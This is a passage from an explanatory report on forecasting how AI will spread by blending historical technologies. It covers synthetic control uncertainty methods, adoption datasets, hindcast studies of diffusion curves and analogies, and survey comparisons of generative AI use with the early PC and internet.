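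The later shock is hard to estimate because nobody has observed it. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate its size from the target's early errors, but acknowledge that all three require strong assumptions connecting the early years to the later ones. They recommend starting with this estimate, then asking how large the shock would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, a company might cancel its plans if fewer than 25 percent of homes would buy the product. If the forecast is 45 percent and uncertainty in the weights could lower it by 4 points, the shock would have to lower it by another 16 points to reach 25 percent.

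Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, also use the target's own errors. Conformal inference tries out possible values and keeps those that would not look strange beside the rest of the data. Applied to a forecast, it would work like this:

1. Suppose that the future figure will be, say, 60 percent, and add it to the target's record.
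2. Fit the blend to the whole record, including the invented year, and find the error in each year.
3. Reject 60 percent if the error in the invented year is unusually large compared with the others.
4. Repeat with other values. The range consists of every value not rejected.

The method is exact if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. It is approximately right if the blend is accurate, the errors keep the same pattern over time, and each error depends only weakly on those long before it. Chernozhukov and colleagues regard these conditions as mild, and note that their method needs a good blend only for the target, whereas a placebo test needs one for every donor.

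Neither method needs later outcomes for the target. In event time the donors' later records already exist, so a forecaster could calculate both ranges for AI today. But four early years and one future year give only five errors, so even the most extreme value has a p-value of 1/5, and any range with more than 80 percent confidence is infinitely wide.

The assumptions are also wrong for a growing technology. While a product is in 2 percent of homes, a sensible blend can hardly miss by more than one or two percentage points. Ten years later it could miss by 30 points, and nothing in the early errors would have indicated this. When errors in Liu and Xu's simulations grew after the event or drifted without returning to a stable level, the 90 percent ranges from Chernozhukov and colleagues' method contained the truth only 72 to 76 percent of the time.

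### Changing the ingredients

The simplest check that needs no theory of errors is to remove one donor at a time and recalculate the estimate. According to the tutorial *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, California's estimated effect for 2000 stayed between −28.35 and −23.49 packs per person whichever donor state was removed. For West Germany, every estimate after reunification remained negative.

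The forecast for the invented technology from the earlier examples, which the full blend matches exactly, is much less robust:

| Donors available | Weights | Blend's yearly fall in price | Blend's firms with a use for it | Forecast share of homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.70 A, 0.30 B | 16% | 68% | 45% |
| Without A | 0.90 B, 0.10 C | 28% | 39% | 73% |
| Without B | 0.77 A, 0.23 C | 9% | 69% | 25% |
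| Without C | 0.70 A, 0.30 B | 16% | 68% | 45% |

The match gets worse when A or B is missing, which explains part of the change. Abadie is more concerned about cases where removing a donor changes the result a lot but hardly affects the early match. The researcher should then check whether something unusual happened to that donor later.

A forecaster should also vary the importance of each attribute, the list of attributes and the starting event. Abadie's standard is that the main conclusion should hold under reasonable changes, and a forecast that ranges from 25 to 73 percent does not meet it.

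These ranges are not probabilities. A wide range shows that the forecast depends on choices somebody could reasonably have made differently, but a narrow range is weaker evidence that the forecast is reliable, because all the donors may bias it in the same direction.

### Borrowing the donors' errors

To put a probability on a range, a forecaster can measure how badly the method would have done on the donors. Liu and Xu turn this into a formal procedure, using a technique called the Jackknife+:

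1. Set aside one donor and hide its later record.
2. From the remaining donors, build one blend for the target and another for the donor set aside.
3. Find how far the second blend missed that donor's actual later outcome.
4. Add this miss to the target's forecast and subtract it, which gives a range.
5. Repeat for every donor and combine the ranges.

With nine donors, the combined range runs from the lowest of the nine lower ends to the highest of the nine upper ends, and it has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome. Suppose that with one donor left out, the forecast for the target is 44 percent and the forecast for that donor is off by 25 points. The range from leaving out that donor is then 19 to 69 percent. If the other eight ranges all lie inside it, it is also the combined range, so one large error can determine the full width.

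The highest possible confidence level is one minus the smallest possible p-value, which is 89 percent with 8 donors and 75 percent with 3. With 3 donors, each blend would also have only two to draw on. With 16 donors, a 95 percent range is infinitely wide.

This approach suits a new technology better than the others because it does not use the target's later outcomes or assume that its errors stay the same over time. It also partly accounts for the donors' different eras, since if a depression slowed one old technology and a war delayed another, the resulting forecast errors widen the range. But technologies from the same decade go through the same shocks, so six household appliances from the 1930s provide much less information about such events than six independent cases would.

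The guarantee depends on the target being no harder to predict than the donors. Liu and Xu simulated targets that responded more strongly than any donor to a shared, drifting influence. With 39 cases and the largest difference they tried, synthetic control ranges meant to contain the outcome at least 90 percent of the time did so only 21 percent of the time. They suggest a rough check that needs no later outcomes, which is to compare how well a blend fits the target's early path with how well blends fit the donors' paths. A fit worse than about 90 percent of the donors' fits is grounds for suspicion. A target can pass this check and still be unusual, particularly if the influence that sets it apart was flat in the early years.

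The donors' errors must also come from the same task as the AI forecast, which draws only on technologies older than AI. If a forecaster tests the method on radio and includes television in the blend, radio has both older and newer donors, which probably makes it easier to predict. A strict hindcast would allow only technologies already on record at the time, but the oldest donors would then have almost nothing to draw on. A similar problem arises if the forecaster chooses the settings that work best on the donors, because the errors on those same donors will then look too small. Liu and Xu's simplest remedy is to fix the settings in advance.

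The errors should also cover the same length of time as the forecast. Liu and Xu's ranges for West Germany were about three times as wide from the eleventh year after reunification onward as in the first ten years. A forecaster looking thirteen years ahead therefore needs the donors' errors at thirteen years, which leaves one error per donor. Even a range made from those errors needs to be checked against the outcomes of past forecasts.

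## Which historical records could supply the donor technologies?

A forecaster needs more donors than the blend will use, because the donors' errors determine the range around the forecast. Several research groups have collected records of past technologies, but most did so to explain economic growth or plan for climate change. Their records often lack something that a blend for AI would need.

### The main collections

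The University of Wisconsin–Madison publishes the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), which has yearly figures for more than 200 technologies. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) uses the 130 technologies that have national records with at least ten data points. The United States has records for 120 of them, while the median country has 23. For 42 technologies, only one country has data.

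*The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes an older collection of data on technology adoption across countries. It includes electricity, computers and the internet, but 44 of its roughly 104 technologies are medical. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) takes the major technologies from CHAT and adds electric cars, wind and solar power, and three generations of mobile networks. Tankwa's (2025) *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* merges 32 sources and lists the year and country of each invention.

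The most convenient record for consumer products is Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), which combines figures from many sources.

Other collections, such as the Santa Fe Institute's performance curve database, record what technologies cost or how well they performed. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of research on forecasting with such curves. A cost record can't be the outcome in an adoption forecast, but it could supply an attribute, such as the yearly fall in price in the earlier examples.

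AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) records sudden jumps in performance and measures each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a figure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

| Collection | Coverage | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HATCH, as used by Greene and colleagues | 5,990 national records, 130 technologies, 228 countries | Technologies first sold from 1743 to 2011 | Market share, production, capacity or number of units |
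| CHAT | About 104 technologies, 161 countries | About 1800 to 2003 | Machines, output or users |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Two centuries, with newer technologies up to 2023 | Machines, output, users or people within network coverage |
| Tankwa | 292 territories | 1720 to 2022 | Adoption levels |
| American household records | One country | 1860 to 2019 | Mostly percent of households |
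| AI Impacts | 38 trends in about 21 areas | Varies, in some cases many centuries | Mostly performance |

The HATCH figures come from an early version of the paper, which gives 5,599 records in another passage.

### A comparable outcome

Comin and Hobijn distinguish two kinds of adoption measure. An extensive measure is the share of potential users who have adopted a technology. It is easy to interpret, but someone has to decide who counts as a potential user, and that group can grow as the technology improves. An intensive measure counts machines or output, which avoids that decision but is harder to interpret. For instance, the number of computers per person rises both when people buy their first computer and when owners buy a second.

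A blend cannot average the share of homes with a radio and the tonnage of steamships. Greene and colleagues get around this by fitting an S-shaped curve to each record:

f(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the level at which growth stops, t₀ is the year when the technology reaches half that level, and k is the steepness of the curve. Because k does not depend on the units, it can be compared across technologies. A technology grows from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in ln(81) ÷ k years, or about 4.4 ÷ k. The median k of 0.16 corresponds to 27.5 years.

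A forecaster could blend these speeds, but would still have to estimate the final level for AI. An S-curve may also be the wrong shape. *Technological progress at national level* reports that S-curves describe adoption well in 27 datasets with good coverage. However, Fink and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of CHAT in which S-curves fit poorly once the measure included how much each user uses the technology. An S-curve is therefore a safer model of the share of firms that use AI than of the amount of computation they use.

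Nuclear weapons have no household adoption figures, so they would need another outcome measure. The number of nuclear-armed states has reached only nine in about 80 years and mostly reflects treaties and secrecy. AI Impacts measured energy released per unit of weight and found that nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They may not have improved energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. Nuclear weapons could therefore be the most extreme donor in the pool or quite ordinary, depending on the measure.

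Records of what technologies did to wages, safety or politics are much rarer than records of how many units people bought. CHAT includes national income, school enrollment and population, but these figures reflect every technology a country uses, so they don't isolate the effect of any one donor. Even a large effect may not stand out in the data. AI Impacts, for example, found that penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in US syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

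### Start dates and missing early years

The forecaster also needs to choose every technology's start date by the same rule. Fink and colleagues use invention dates, but these mark different kinds of events. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype and 4G networks from their commercial launch in Norway. If the start date for AI is the release of a widely used product, the donors' start dates should be too.

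Many records also begin long after the start date:

| Technology | Start date | First year of data | Years missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1954 | 1983 | 29 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 2010 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 1979 | 1 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 2000 | 9 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 2007 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2012 | 3 |

A forecaster using these dates and four years of AI data could compare AI's early path only with those of wind power and 4G. The 4G figures count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. A later start date would fill some of the gaps, but it would have to mark the same stage of development as AI's start date.

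Nearly all of CHAT's sources are annual, and some of the oldest records have gaps of several years, so a forecaster would usually have to reduce monthly surveys of AI use to yearly figures.

### Attributes known in advance

Greene and colleagues collected data on ten characteristics of each technology, including the year it was first sold, its size and price, how long it lasts, and whether individuals or firms buy it. The table converts some of their median speeds into years.

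| Group of technologies | Median steepness (k) | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted by individuals | 0.22 | 20 |
| Adopted by firms | 0.16 | 27 |
| Adopted by both | 0.12 | 37 |
| Digital | 0.26 | 17 |
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 |

AI belongs in two of these groups. It would take 17 years as a digital technology, but 37 as one that both individuals and firms adopt. Matching on both attributes at once would help if there were enough suitable donors, but no combination of technology and country characteristics explained more than 32 percent of the variation in speed. Two technologies that match on all of them can still spread at very different rates.

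Newer technologies spread faster. The time taken to spread from 10 to 90 percent fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in the data to about 7 for the newest, which went on sale in 2011. Greene and colleagues caution that the older technologies may also be more complex and more radical. The trend creates a convex hull problem for a blend, because no weighted average of donors from 2011 or earlier can match the release year of a technology first sold in 2022. A forecaster could leave out the release year, but it is one of the most reliable predictors in the data.

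Some characteristics depend on judgment or arbitrary cutoffs. In *Growth projections of hydrogen electrolysis worldwide with evidence from historical analogs*, Zielonka, Greene and colleagues used HATCH to choose analogues for equipment that makes hydrogen from water. They note that expert judgment determined who counts as a technology's adopters. They classified material use as high if it was above 1 kilogram per dollar of value, and calculated 1.047 for hydrogen. If they had assumed a hydrogen price 5 percent higher, they would have classified its material use as medium and selected different analogues.

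They also classified technologies with fewer than a thousand parts as simple, those with up to a million as design-intensive, and those with more as complex. It is unclear how to count the parts of an AI model.

Hindsight is another risk. A forecaster in 1985 might have classified the personal computer as a product for firms and hobbyists, while someone compiling a dataset today knows that households bought it too. Greene and colleagues average the country characteristics from the first year of data up to the year when the technology reached half of its final level. This is reasonable for explaining past growth, but someone forecasting from the fourth year would not have had those figures. A forecast should use each attribute's value from when the past technology was as old as AI is now.

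### The technologies that failed

HATCH includes only technologies with public adoption data, and Greene and colleagues acknowledge that this favors successful ones. Researchers then narrow the pool further. Fink and colleagues kept only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. In their work on hydrogen, Zielonka and colleagues required data from at least 50 countries, which excludes any product that failed in its home market.

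Suppose 30 products were each in about 5 percent of homes after four years. Ten of them reached 60 percent by year 15, and the other 20 disappeared. If the dataset includes only the ten successes, the forecast for a new product with the same early adoption is 60 percent, but the average of all 30 is 20 percent. A close match to the early years would not reveal this error, and changing the weights would not correct it, because every donor in the dataset succeeded.

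The bias matters less for a technology that has already passed the stage at which most fail. AI is on sale and widely used, so the bias is less likely to distort a forecast of how many firms will use it than a forecast for a household robot that nobody has yet sold in large numbers.

Curve fitting removes more records. Greene and colleagues dropped those that did not closely follow an S-curve or that showed any decline, which left 1,750 of the 5,990. They also dropped records with a k above 1, meaning growth from 10 to 90 percent in less than 4.4 years, because such growth might be implausible. This rule excludes the fastest technologies, which someone forecasting AI might most want to examine. Greene and colleagues tested other cutoffs, and a forecaster should do the same.

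AI Impacts' record has the opposite bias, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a century that was also a clear break from the earlier pattern. Some of the trends cover many centuries, so the rate is only about one such jump per thousand years of record, or a 1 percent chance per decade. A forecaster could use this rate as a rough guide to how much probability a mixture should reserve for a sudden break, although recent decades may differ from the long-run average.

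### Electricity in the United States

Electricity has good records by historical standards, but its apparent speed depends heavily on how it is measured. The earlier example counted from 1882, when Edison's Pearl Street Station opened in New York. Visualizing Energy's *United States electricity history in four charts* dates the start of the modern electric industry to a hydroelectric plant at Niagara in 1896.

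According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the 1940 census was the first to include a question about home lighting, and 78.7 percent of occupied homes had electric lights. That was 58 years after Pearl Street opened but only 44 after Niagara. Counting from 1882, electricity's counterpart to AI in 2035 is 1895, the year before the Niagara plant opened. Counting from 1896 moves the counterpart to 1909.

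The choice of units makes an even larger difference. By 1940, 79 percent of homes had electric light, so that share could grow by a factor of only 1.27 before reaching 100 percent. CHAT records the kilowatt-hours produced, which have no such limit. Suppose that by 1970 all homes had electricity, and that average use in homes with electricity had grown by 5 percent a year since 1940. Even if the number of homes had stayed the same, household consumption would have grown by a factor of 1.27 × 4.32, or about 5.5. Electricity in 1940 would then have been at 79 percent of its 1970 level measured by the share of homes, but at 18 percent measured by household consumption.

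| Average gain per year up to 1940 | Share of homes with electric light | Household consumption, as a share of its 1970 level |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1882 | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Counting from 1896 | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |

The fastest of these four versions of electricity is almost six times as fast as the slowest. Fitting an S-curve would remove the effect of the start date, because the curve's steepness doesn't depend on it, but the forecaster would still have to decide which point on the curve corresponds to AI today.

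Zielonka and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out electricity, because they considered it more than one technology. Our World in Data has separate household figures for refrigerators, washing machines and radios, which are easier to date and measure. These could be good donors for a single AI product, such as a chatbot. They match AI as a whole less well, because AI has many uses and each appliance covers only a small part of what electricity did.

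## Have forecasts built on past technologies matched what happened?

Researchers can test a forecasting method on old technologies by hiding the later part of each record, forecasting it and measuring the errors. There is little evidence of this kind. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) screened 5,498 search results and found only 25 relevant studies that extrapolate technological trends. They note that no method is generally accepted as the best.

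Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test than most. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, they forecast 120 technologies from their early data and compared the forecasts with what happened. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, and some forecasts changed in the later one.

### One curve for 120 technologies

The researchers started with 1,362 records and discarded most of them.

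| Reason for removal | Records removed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten data points | 404 |
| Had not passed 80 percent of the estimated ceiling | 290 |
| Fewer than five data points below 35 percent of the ceiling | 211 |
| A better record of the same technology existed | 302 |
| Doubtful ceiling or erratic data | 34 |
| Almost the same fluctuations as another record | 1 |

The remaining 120 range from medieval monasteries to household internet access. They include examples of all three usual precedents for AI: British electricity production, the world's nuclear weapons and internet access in American homes.

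The researchers assume that each technology's growth rate falls as it approaches its ceiling:

growth rate = k[1 − (Y ÷ L)^β]

Y is the current level, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and β sets the shape of the slowdown. This gives the curve

Y(t) = L ÷ [1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀))]^(1/β)

where t₀ shifts the curve earlier or later. With β = 1, it is the S-curve that Greene and colleagues fitted to the HATCH records. Wagenvoort and colleagues use β = 2/3 for every technology, which makes growth slow down sooner. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate has already fallen by 14 percent, compared with 5 percent under the older curve.

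After they rescaled each record for its own ceiling, speed and timing, this curve explained 93 percent of the variance. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose three numbers for each technology using its whole history, and other S-curves fit almost as well. In a seminar on earlier work with 47 technologies, co-author Doyne Farmer used the Gompertz curve, whose growth rate falls steadily from the start. The Gompertz curve also fits the 120 records well in hindsight, but when the researchers used it to forecast from early data, its forecasts were typically about half the actual values. A good fit to complete histories was therefore a poor guide to which curve would forecast well.

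### Forecasts from the first 5 percent

The main test has four steps:

1. Cut off the record when the technology reaches 5 percent of its eventual ceiling.
2. Start with a wide range of possible values for the ceiling, speed, timing and noise, set by the same rule for every technology.
3. Use the early data to raise the probability of the combinations that fit and lower the probability of the others.
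4. Draw 10,000 combinations, simulate a future from each, and take the median as the forecast.

Only 68 of the technologies had at least five data points by the 5 percent mark.

Each error is |ln(forecast ÷ actual)|, so forecasts of half and twice the true figure both score 0.69. The table gives the median errors converted back into factors. A factor of 2 means the typical forecast was either half or twice the true figure.

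| When the technology actually reached | β = 2/3 | β = 1 | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

According to the paper's summary, the typical error is within a factor of two, but the errors in every row except the first are larger. The discrepancy may come from reading a log error of 1 as 100 percent, when it means a factor of about 2.7. A typical error of a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 is still respectable for forecasts that often look decades ahead, but the errors were larger for half of the technologies.

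Forecasts made later are more accurate. Averaged over all later stages, the typical error falls from a factor of 2.5 for forecasts made at 5 percent of the ceiling to 2.1 at 10 percent, 1.8 at 25 percent and 1.4 at 50 percent.

The main difficulty, as with Product X, is that early growth contains very little information about the ceiling. Suppose two technologies both start out growing at 30 percent a year and have reached the same size, which is 5 percent of the ceiling for one and 0.5 percent for the other. Under the formula above, the first is now growing at about 26 percent a year and the second at about 29 percent. Ordinary noise easily hides a gap that small, even though the second technology will end up ten times as large as the first.

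In this situation, the forecasts depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Forecasts of the final level were a little better when the researchers made them at 5 percent of the ceiling than at 10 or 25 percent. They suspect this happened because their starting range for the ceiling was very wide.

### Were the ranges honest?

Each forecast is a full distribution, so the researchers could also check its calibration by finding the percentile at which each actual outcome fell. Too many outcomes fell near the top, so technologies outgrew the forecasts' upper limits more often than predicted. One reason is that the estimated growth rates were typically about 25 percent too low at the 5 percent mark.

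The researchers corrected this by stretching each distribution around its median, m. They replaced every value y above the median with

m × (y ÷ m)^w

and used the square root of w as the exponent for values below it, where the forecasts needed less correction. For forecasts made at 5 percent of the ceiling, w is 1.93. If the median forecast is 40 million users and the original range is 20 to 80 million, the new range is about 15 to 152 million. The median stays the same, so this widens the range without making the forecast itself any more accurate.

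Before the adjustment, the stated and actual frequencies differed by up to 30 percentage points. After it, the largest gap was 14 points, which chance alone could produce with 68 technologies. The researchers chose w using these same technologies, but when they left out each one in turn and chose w from the others, the largest gap was still between 14 and 15 points.

### Successes only

The test is narrower than an AI forecaster would need, because every technology in it reached at least 80 percent of its estimated ceiling and none failed early. The researchers also removed the data on any later decline, as with telegrams and steamships. The results were similar when they restored the 34 records of doubtful quality, but those records did not add a representative set of failures.

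The forecasts also used some information from the future. The researchers chose the curve's shape, the way errors carry over from one year to the next, and the starting ranges after looking at the full histories, which a forecaster in 1950 could not have done. They used the same choices for all 120 technologies, which limits the advantage.

Also, forecasters can tell only in hindsight when a technology reached 5 percent of its ceiling. Wagenvoort and colleagues applied the method to solar power, which has decades of data, and estimated that it is between 0.3 and 14 percent of the way to its ceiling. Someone forecasting AI would not know which of the accuracy figures applied.

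For solar power in 2050, the later version of the paper gives a median of about 85 petawatt-hours a year and a 90 percent range of 18 to 290. The earlier version gave a similar median but a wider range, 13 to 470. The world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity in total in 2024. It is too early to check this forecast or the projections for direct air capture.

The method also cannot predict the effect of a new policy. Nuclear power grew rapidly in the 1970s, then slowed abruptly after accidents and tighter regulation. Wagenvoort and colleagues chose nuclear power as a hard case because its early data showed no sign of the slowdown. The records cover only adoption, not its consequences.

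### Canals count as much as mobile phones

Wagenvoort and colleagues' method is an alternative to a weighted blend because it treats all 120 technologies alike. It uses past technologies to set the shape of the curve and the plausible range of speeds, and the new technology's own early record to determine the rest of the forecast. If it works as well as a blend, forecasters have little reason to argue about whether AI is more like electricity or the internet.

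The study has some evidence on whether resemblance between technologies would help forecasts. The ten information and communication technologies had a median initial growth rate of 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the others. At those rates, growing from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 17 years and 28 years, respectively. The 17-year figure matches what Greene and colleagues found for digital technologies. But growth rates varied so much within each group that the difference was not statistically significant.

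The date of introduction looks more useful. Growth rates were about 1 percent higher for each later year of introduction, so a technology introduced 70 years after another would typically grow about twice as fast. The data may exaggerate this trend because they leave out recent technologies that spread too slowly to have reached 80 percent of their ceiling.

Forecasts made when a technology was at 5 percent of its ceiling became substantially more accurate when the researchers took its approximate stage into account, adjusting the starting ranges to suit technologies at roughly 2 to 9 percent of their ceilings. A forecaster might therefore gain more from good evidence about AI's ceiling than from a better list of precedents.

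### Choosing analogues for new electronics

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested resemblance between products as a basis for forecasting. They used 23 older products, such as fax machines and camcorders, to forecast American sales of 21 products launched after 1995, such as smartphones and digital cameras.

They forecast sales with the Bass model, which marketing researchers have used since 1969:

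new buyers this year = (p + q × Y ÷ m)(m − Y)

Y is the number of people who have already bought the product, and m is the number who eventually will. The other two numbers are p, which measures how readily people buy without waiting for others, and q, which measures how strongly existing owners influence everyone else.

These numbers can't be estimated from a product's sales before it launches, so Goodwin and colleagues borrowed p and q from older products. They scored every product on 13 attributes, including whether it was portable, whether a substitute threatened it, and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it. They took m from each new product's own later sales, so every method used information that a real forecaster would not have.

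The table gives the average error in yearly sales, as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales. The last column excludes the personal video recorder because most methods did very badly on it.

| Source of p and q | Error, all 21 products | Error without video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| One older product chosen at random | 69% | 66% |
| Nearest match | 65% | 61% |
| Three nearest, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | 59% | 50% |
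| Five nearest, weighted equally | 53% | 47% |
| All 23, weighted equally | 53% | 51% |
| Regression on the attributes | 54% | 51% |
| Best single analogue, chosen in hindsight | 30% | 30% |
| The new product's own sales | 14% | 14% |

Averaging several analogues clearly beat using one, and most of the gain came from the first five or six products. Choosing analogues by resemblance made much less difference. The most similar product was not significantly better than one picked at random, and there was no strong evidence that the three or five most similar beat the same number of random picks.

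The best analogue, chosen in hindsight, had an error of 30 percent, so the pool usually contained a fairly good precedent, but matching on the 13 attributes did not identify it. For DVD players, the nearest match gave an error of 113 percent, while the average of the five nearest gave 16 percent. For smartphones, resemblance helped, and the three nearest products gave an error of 29 percent, compared with 60 percent for all 23. A forecaster could not have known in advance which case would apply.

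Goodwin and colleagues found that the influence of existing owners, q, was much higher for the newer products, perhaps because the internet spread word of mouth or because prices fell faster. The data available in 1995 did not show this increase, and even the regression put q too low by 0.26 on average. This is another version of the convex hull problem, because no choice among the old products could have corrected the error. Goodwin and colleagues suggest using recent analogues, despite their short histories, or adjusting the older ones for the trend.

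The study only partly tests a fitted blend. Its similarity measure weighted all 13 attributes equally, although only some mattered in the regressions. The study also ranked products by how close each was to the target, without checking whether their average matched it. Weights fitted as in synthetic control might have given better forecasts, or they might have fitted noise, since there were only 23 products.

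### Conflicts, investments and company earnings

Some outcomes that people want to forecast with the nuclear analogy are decisions, such as whether rival governments will sign a treaty. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested analogies on decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts listed past cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict at hand, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then used a fixed procedure to turn their answers into a forecast.

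These forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Experts who made forecasts without the procedure were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Accuracy was 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. That group may have known more about conflicts, so the extra 14 points are weak evidence for using more analogies. Working with others did not improve accuracy.

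The study supports using analogies systematically, but it does not test a numerical blend. Governments either sign a treaty or reject it, so the administrator had to choose one outcome instead of averaging several.

Research on business forecasts also favors larger sets of cases. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, a study of private-equity investments, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that a reference class, meaning a broad set of comparable past cases, worked better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. Those analogies might have come to mind because they were vivid or because the investor had worked on them. Forecasters could likewise be choosing electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet as precedents for AI because they are well known.

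Matching on recent history has worked for company earnings. In *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Easton, Kapons and colleagues forecast a company's earnings from what happened next at companies whose earnings had recently followed a similar path. This was more accurate than assuming no change, using popular regression models, or matching in more complicated ways. But companies report earnings every year under broadly similar rules, so forecasters can find far more close matches among them than in the history of technology.

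### A hindcast for weighted blends

None of these technology studies fits weights that make a blend match a technology's attributes and then compares the blend's forecast with history. The data for such a test largely exist, and it could work like this:

1. Choose an outcome that is comparable across technologies, such as the share of potential users who have adopted. Set one rule for start dates and a short list of attributes that were measurable at the time.
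2. Take one technology and hide everything after its fourth year, to match AI's record.
3. Calculate donor weights from its attributes and early adoption, using penalized synthetic control.
4. Forecast its adoption in years 8 and 13 (2030 and 2035 on AI's clock).
5. Make the same forecasts with three simpler methods, and record every method's errors and how often its ranges contain the outcome.
6. Repeat for every technology.

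Each of the simpler methods isolates one part of the blend.

| Simpler method | What a clear win for the blend would mean |
|---|---|
| Nearest match | Combining donors helps |
| Equal average of all donors | The fitted weights help |
| Pooled curve, as in the 120-technology study | Resemblance adds something to the technology's own early data |

The pooled curve is the hardest of the three to replace because it has already been reasonably accurate. The equal average is also a serious contender because it did well for electronics. If a weighted blend beat only the nearest match, that would show that averaging is useful, but it would not justify the effort of calculating weights.

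The forecaster should run both a strict hindcast, which uses only the donors on record at the time, and a looser one, which uses donors of any date. In the strict version, a blend for American canals, whose record starts in 1800, could use only monasteries and ships from the 120-technology dataset. If the blend wins only in the looser version, it probably depends on donors newer than the target, and no such donors exist for AI.

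The forecaster could choose the penalty and the importance of each attribute using technologies introduced before 1950, then test those choices on later technologies. This would also show whether the blend keeps falling behind as technologies speed up, as the electronics forecasts did.

The number of technologies limits what the test could detect. Only 42 of the 120 records measure shares, and some of those have few data points from the early years. If all 42 were usable, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction in typical error from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.9. This assumes that the difference between the blend's log error and the pooled curve's has a standard deviation of 0.6 across technologies. With 20 technologies, the error would have to fall to a factor of about 1.7 for the same chance of detection. In a simple count of wins, the blend would have to beat the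 pooled curve in at least 28 of 42 cases, or 15 of 20, for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

A forecaster could also combine the two approaches. The pooled curve needs a starting range for the new technology's speed and ceiling, and that range is currently the same for canals and mobile phones. A blend of similar technologies could supply a narrower range, which early data would update. If those technologies were misleading, a few years of data would help correct the estimated speed, but not the ceiling.

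## How does the early spread of generative AI compare with that of earlier technologies?

Early data can correct a forecast only if comparable data exist for the older technologies at the same age. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the closest comparison for generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video on request. Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions to a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, using wording copied from an old government survey. In 1984, government interviewers asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. The new question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Both surveys also covered use outside work, and from 2001 the government asked whether people used the internet anywhere.

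Bick and colleagues measure each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. For computers this is the IBM PC, released in August 1981, and for generative AI it is ChatGPT, released in November 2022. For the internet they chose April 1995, when the National Science Foundation closed its own network and commercial traffic could flow freely.

| | AI, late 2024, first published | AI, late 2024, revised | AI, February 2026 | Computers, October 1984 | Internet, mid-1998 |
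|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since start | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Use at work | 27% | 32% | 43% | 25% | no data |
| Use outside work | 34% | 38% | 51% | 5% | no data |
| Any use | 40% | 45% | 58% | 20% | about 30% |

The internet figure is a straight-line estimate between 20 percent in the second year and 60 percent in the seventh. The government first asked about computers when the IBM PC was just over three years old, so the original study had to compare AI at two years with computers at three. ChatGPT reached the IBM PC's age at that survey in February 2026. The researchers' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, now allow a comparison at equal ages, and AI is well ahead in every row.

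The start date for computers is disputable. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular machines went on sale, would make computer adoption look even slower. But the 1984 question covered any computer, so the 25 percent includes people such as clerks at terminals connected to mainframes, an older technology that offices had long before 1981.

Similar kinds of workers took up computers and AI first. In 2024, about 40 percent of workers with a degree used AI at work, compared with 20 percent of those without one, and computer use in 1984 followed much the same pattern. The occupations that used computers most in 1984 also tended to use AI most in 2024 (a correlation of 0.66), although AI use was spread more evenly. This gives some support for using computers as a donor for AI, but many other office tools would probably show the same pattern.

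### Why the revised figures are higher

The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The later journal version used the same 2024 surveys but weighted the answers differently, and concluded that AI had spread faster than the PC.

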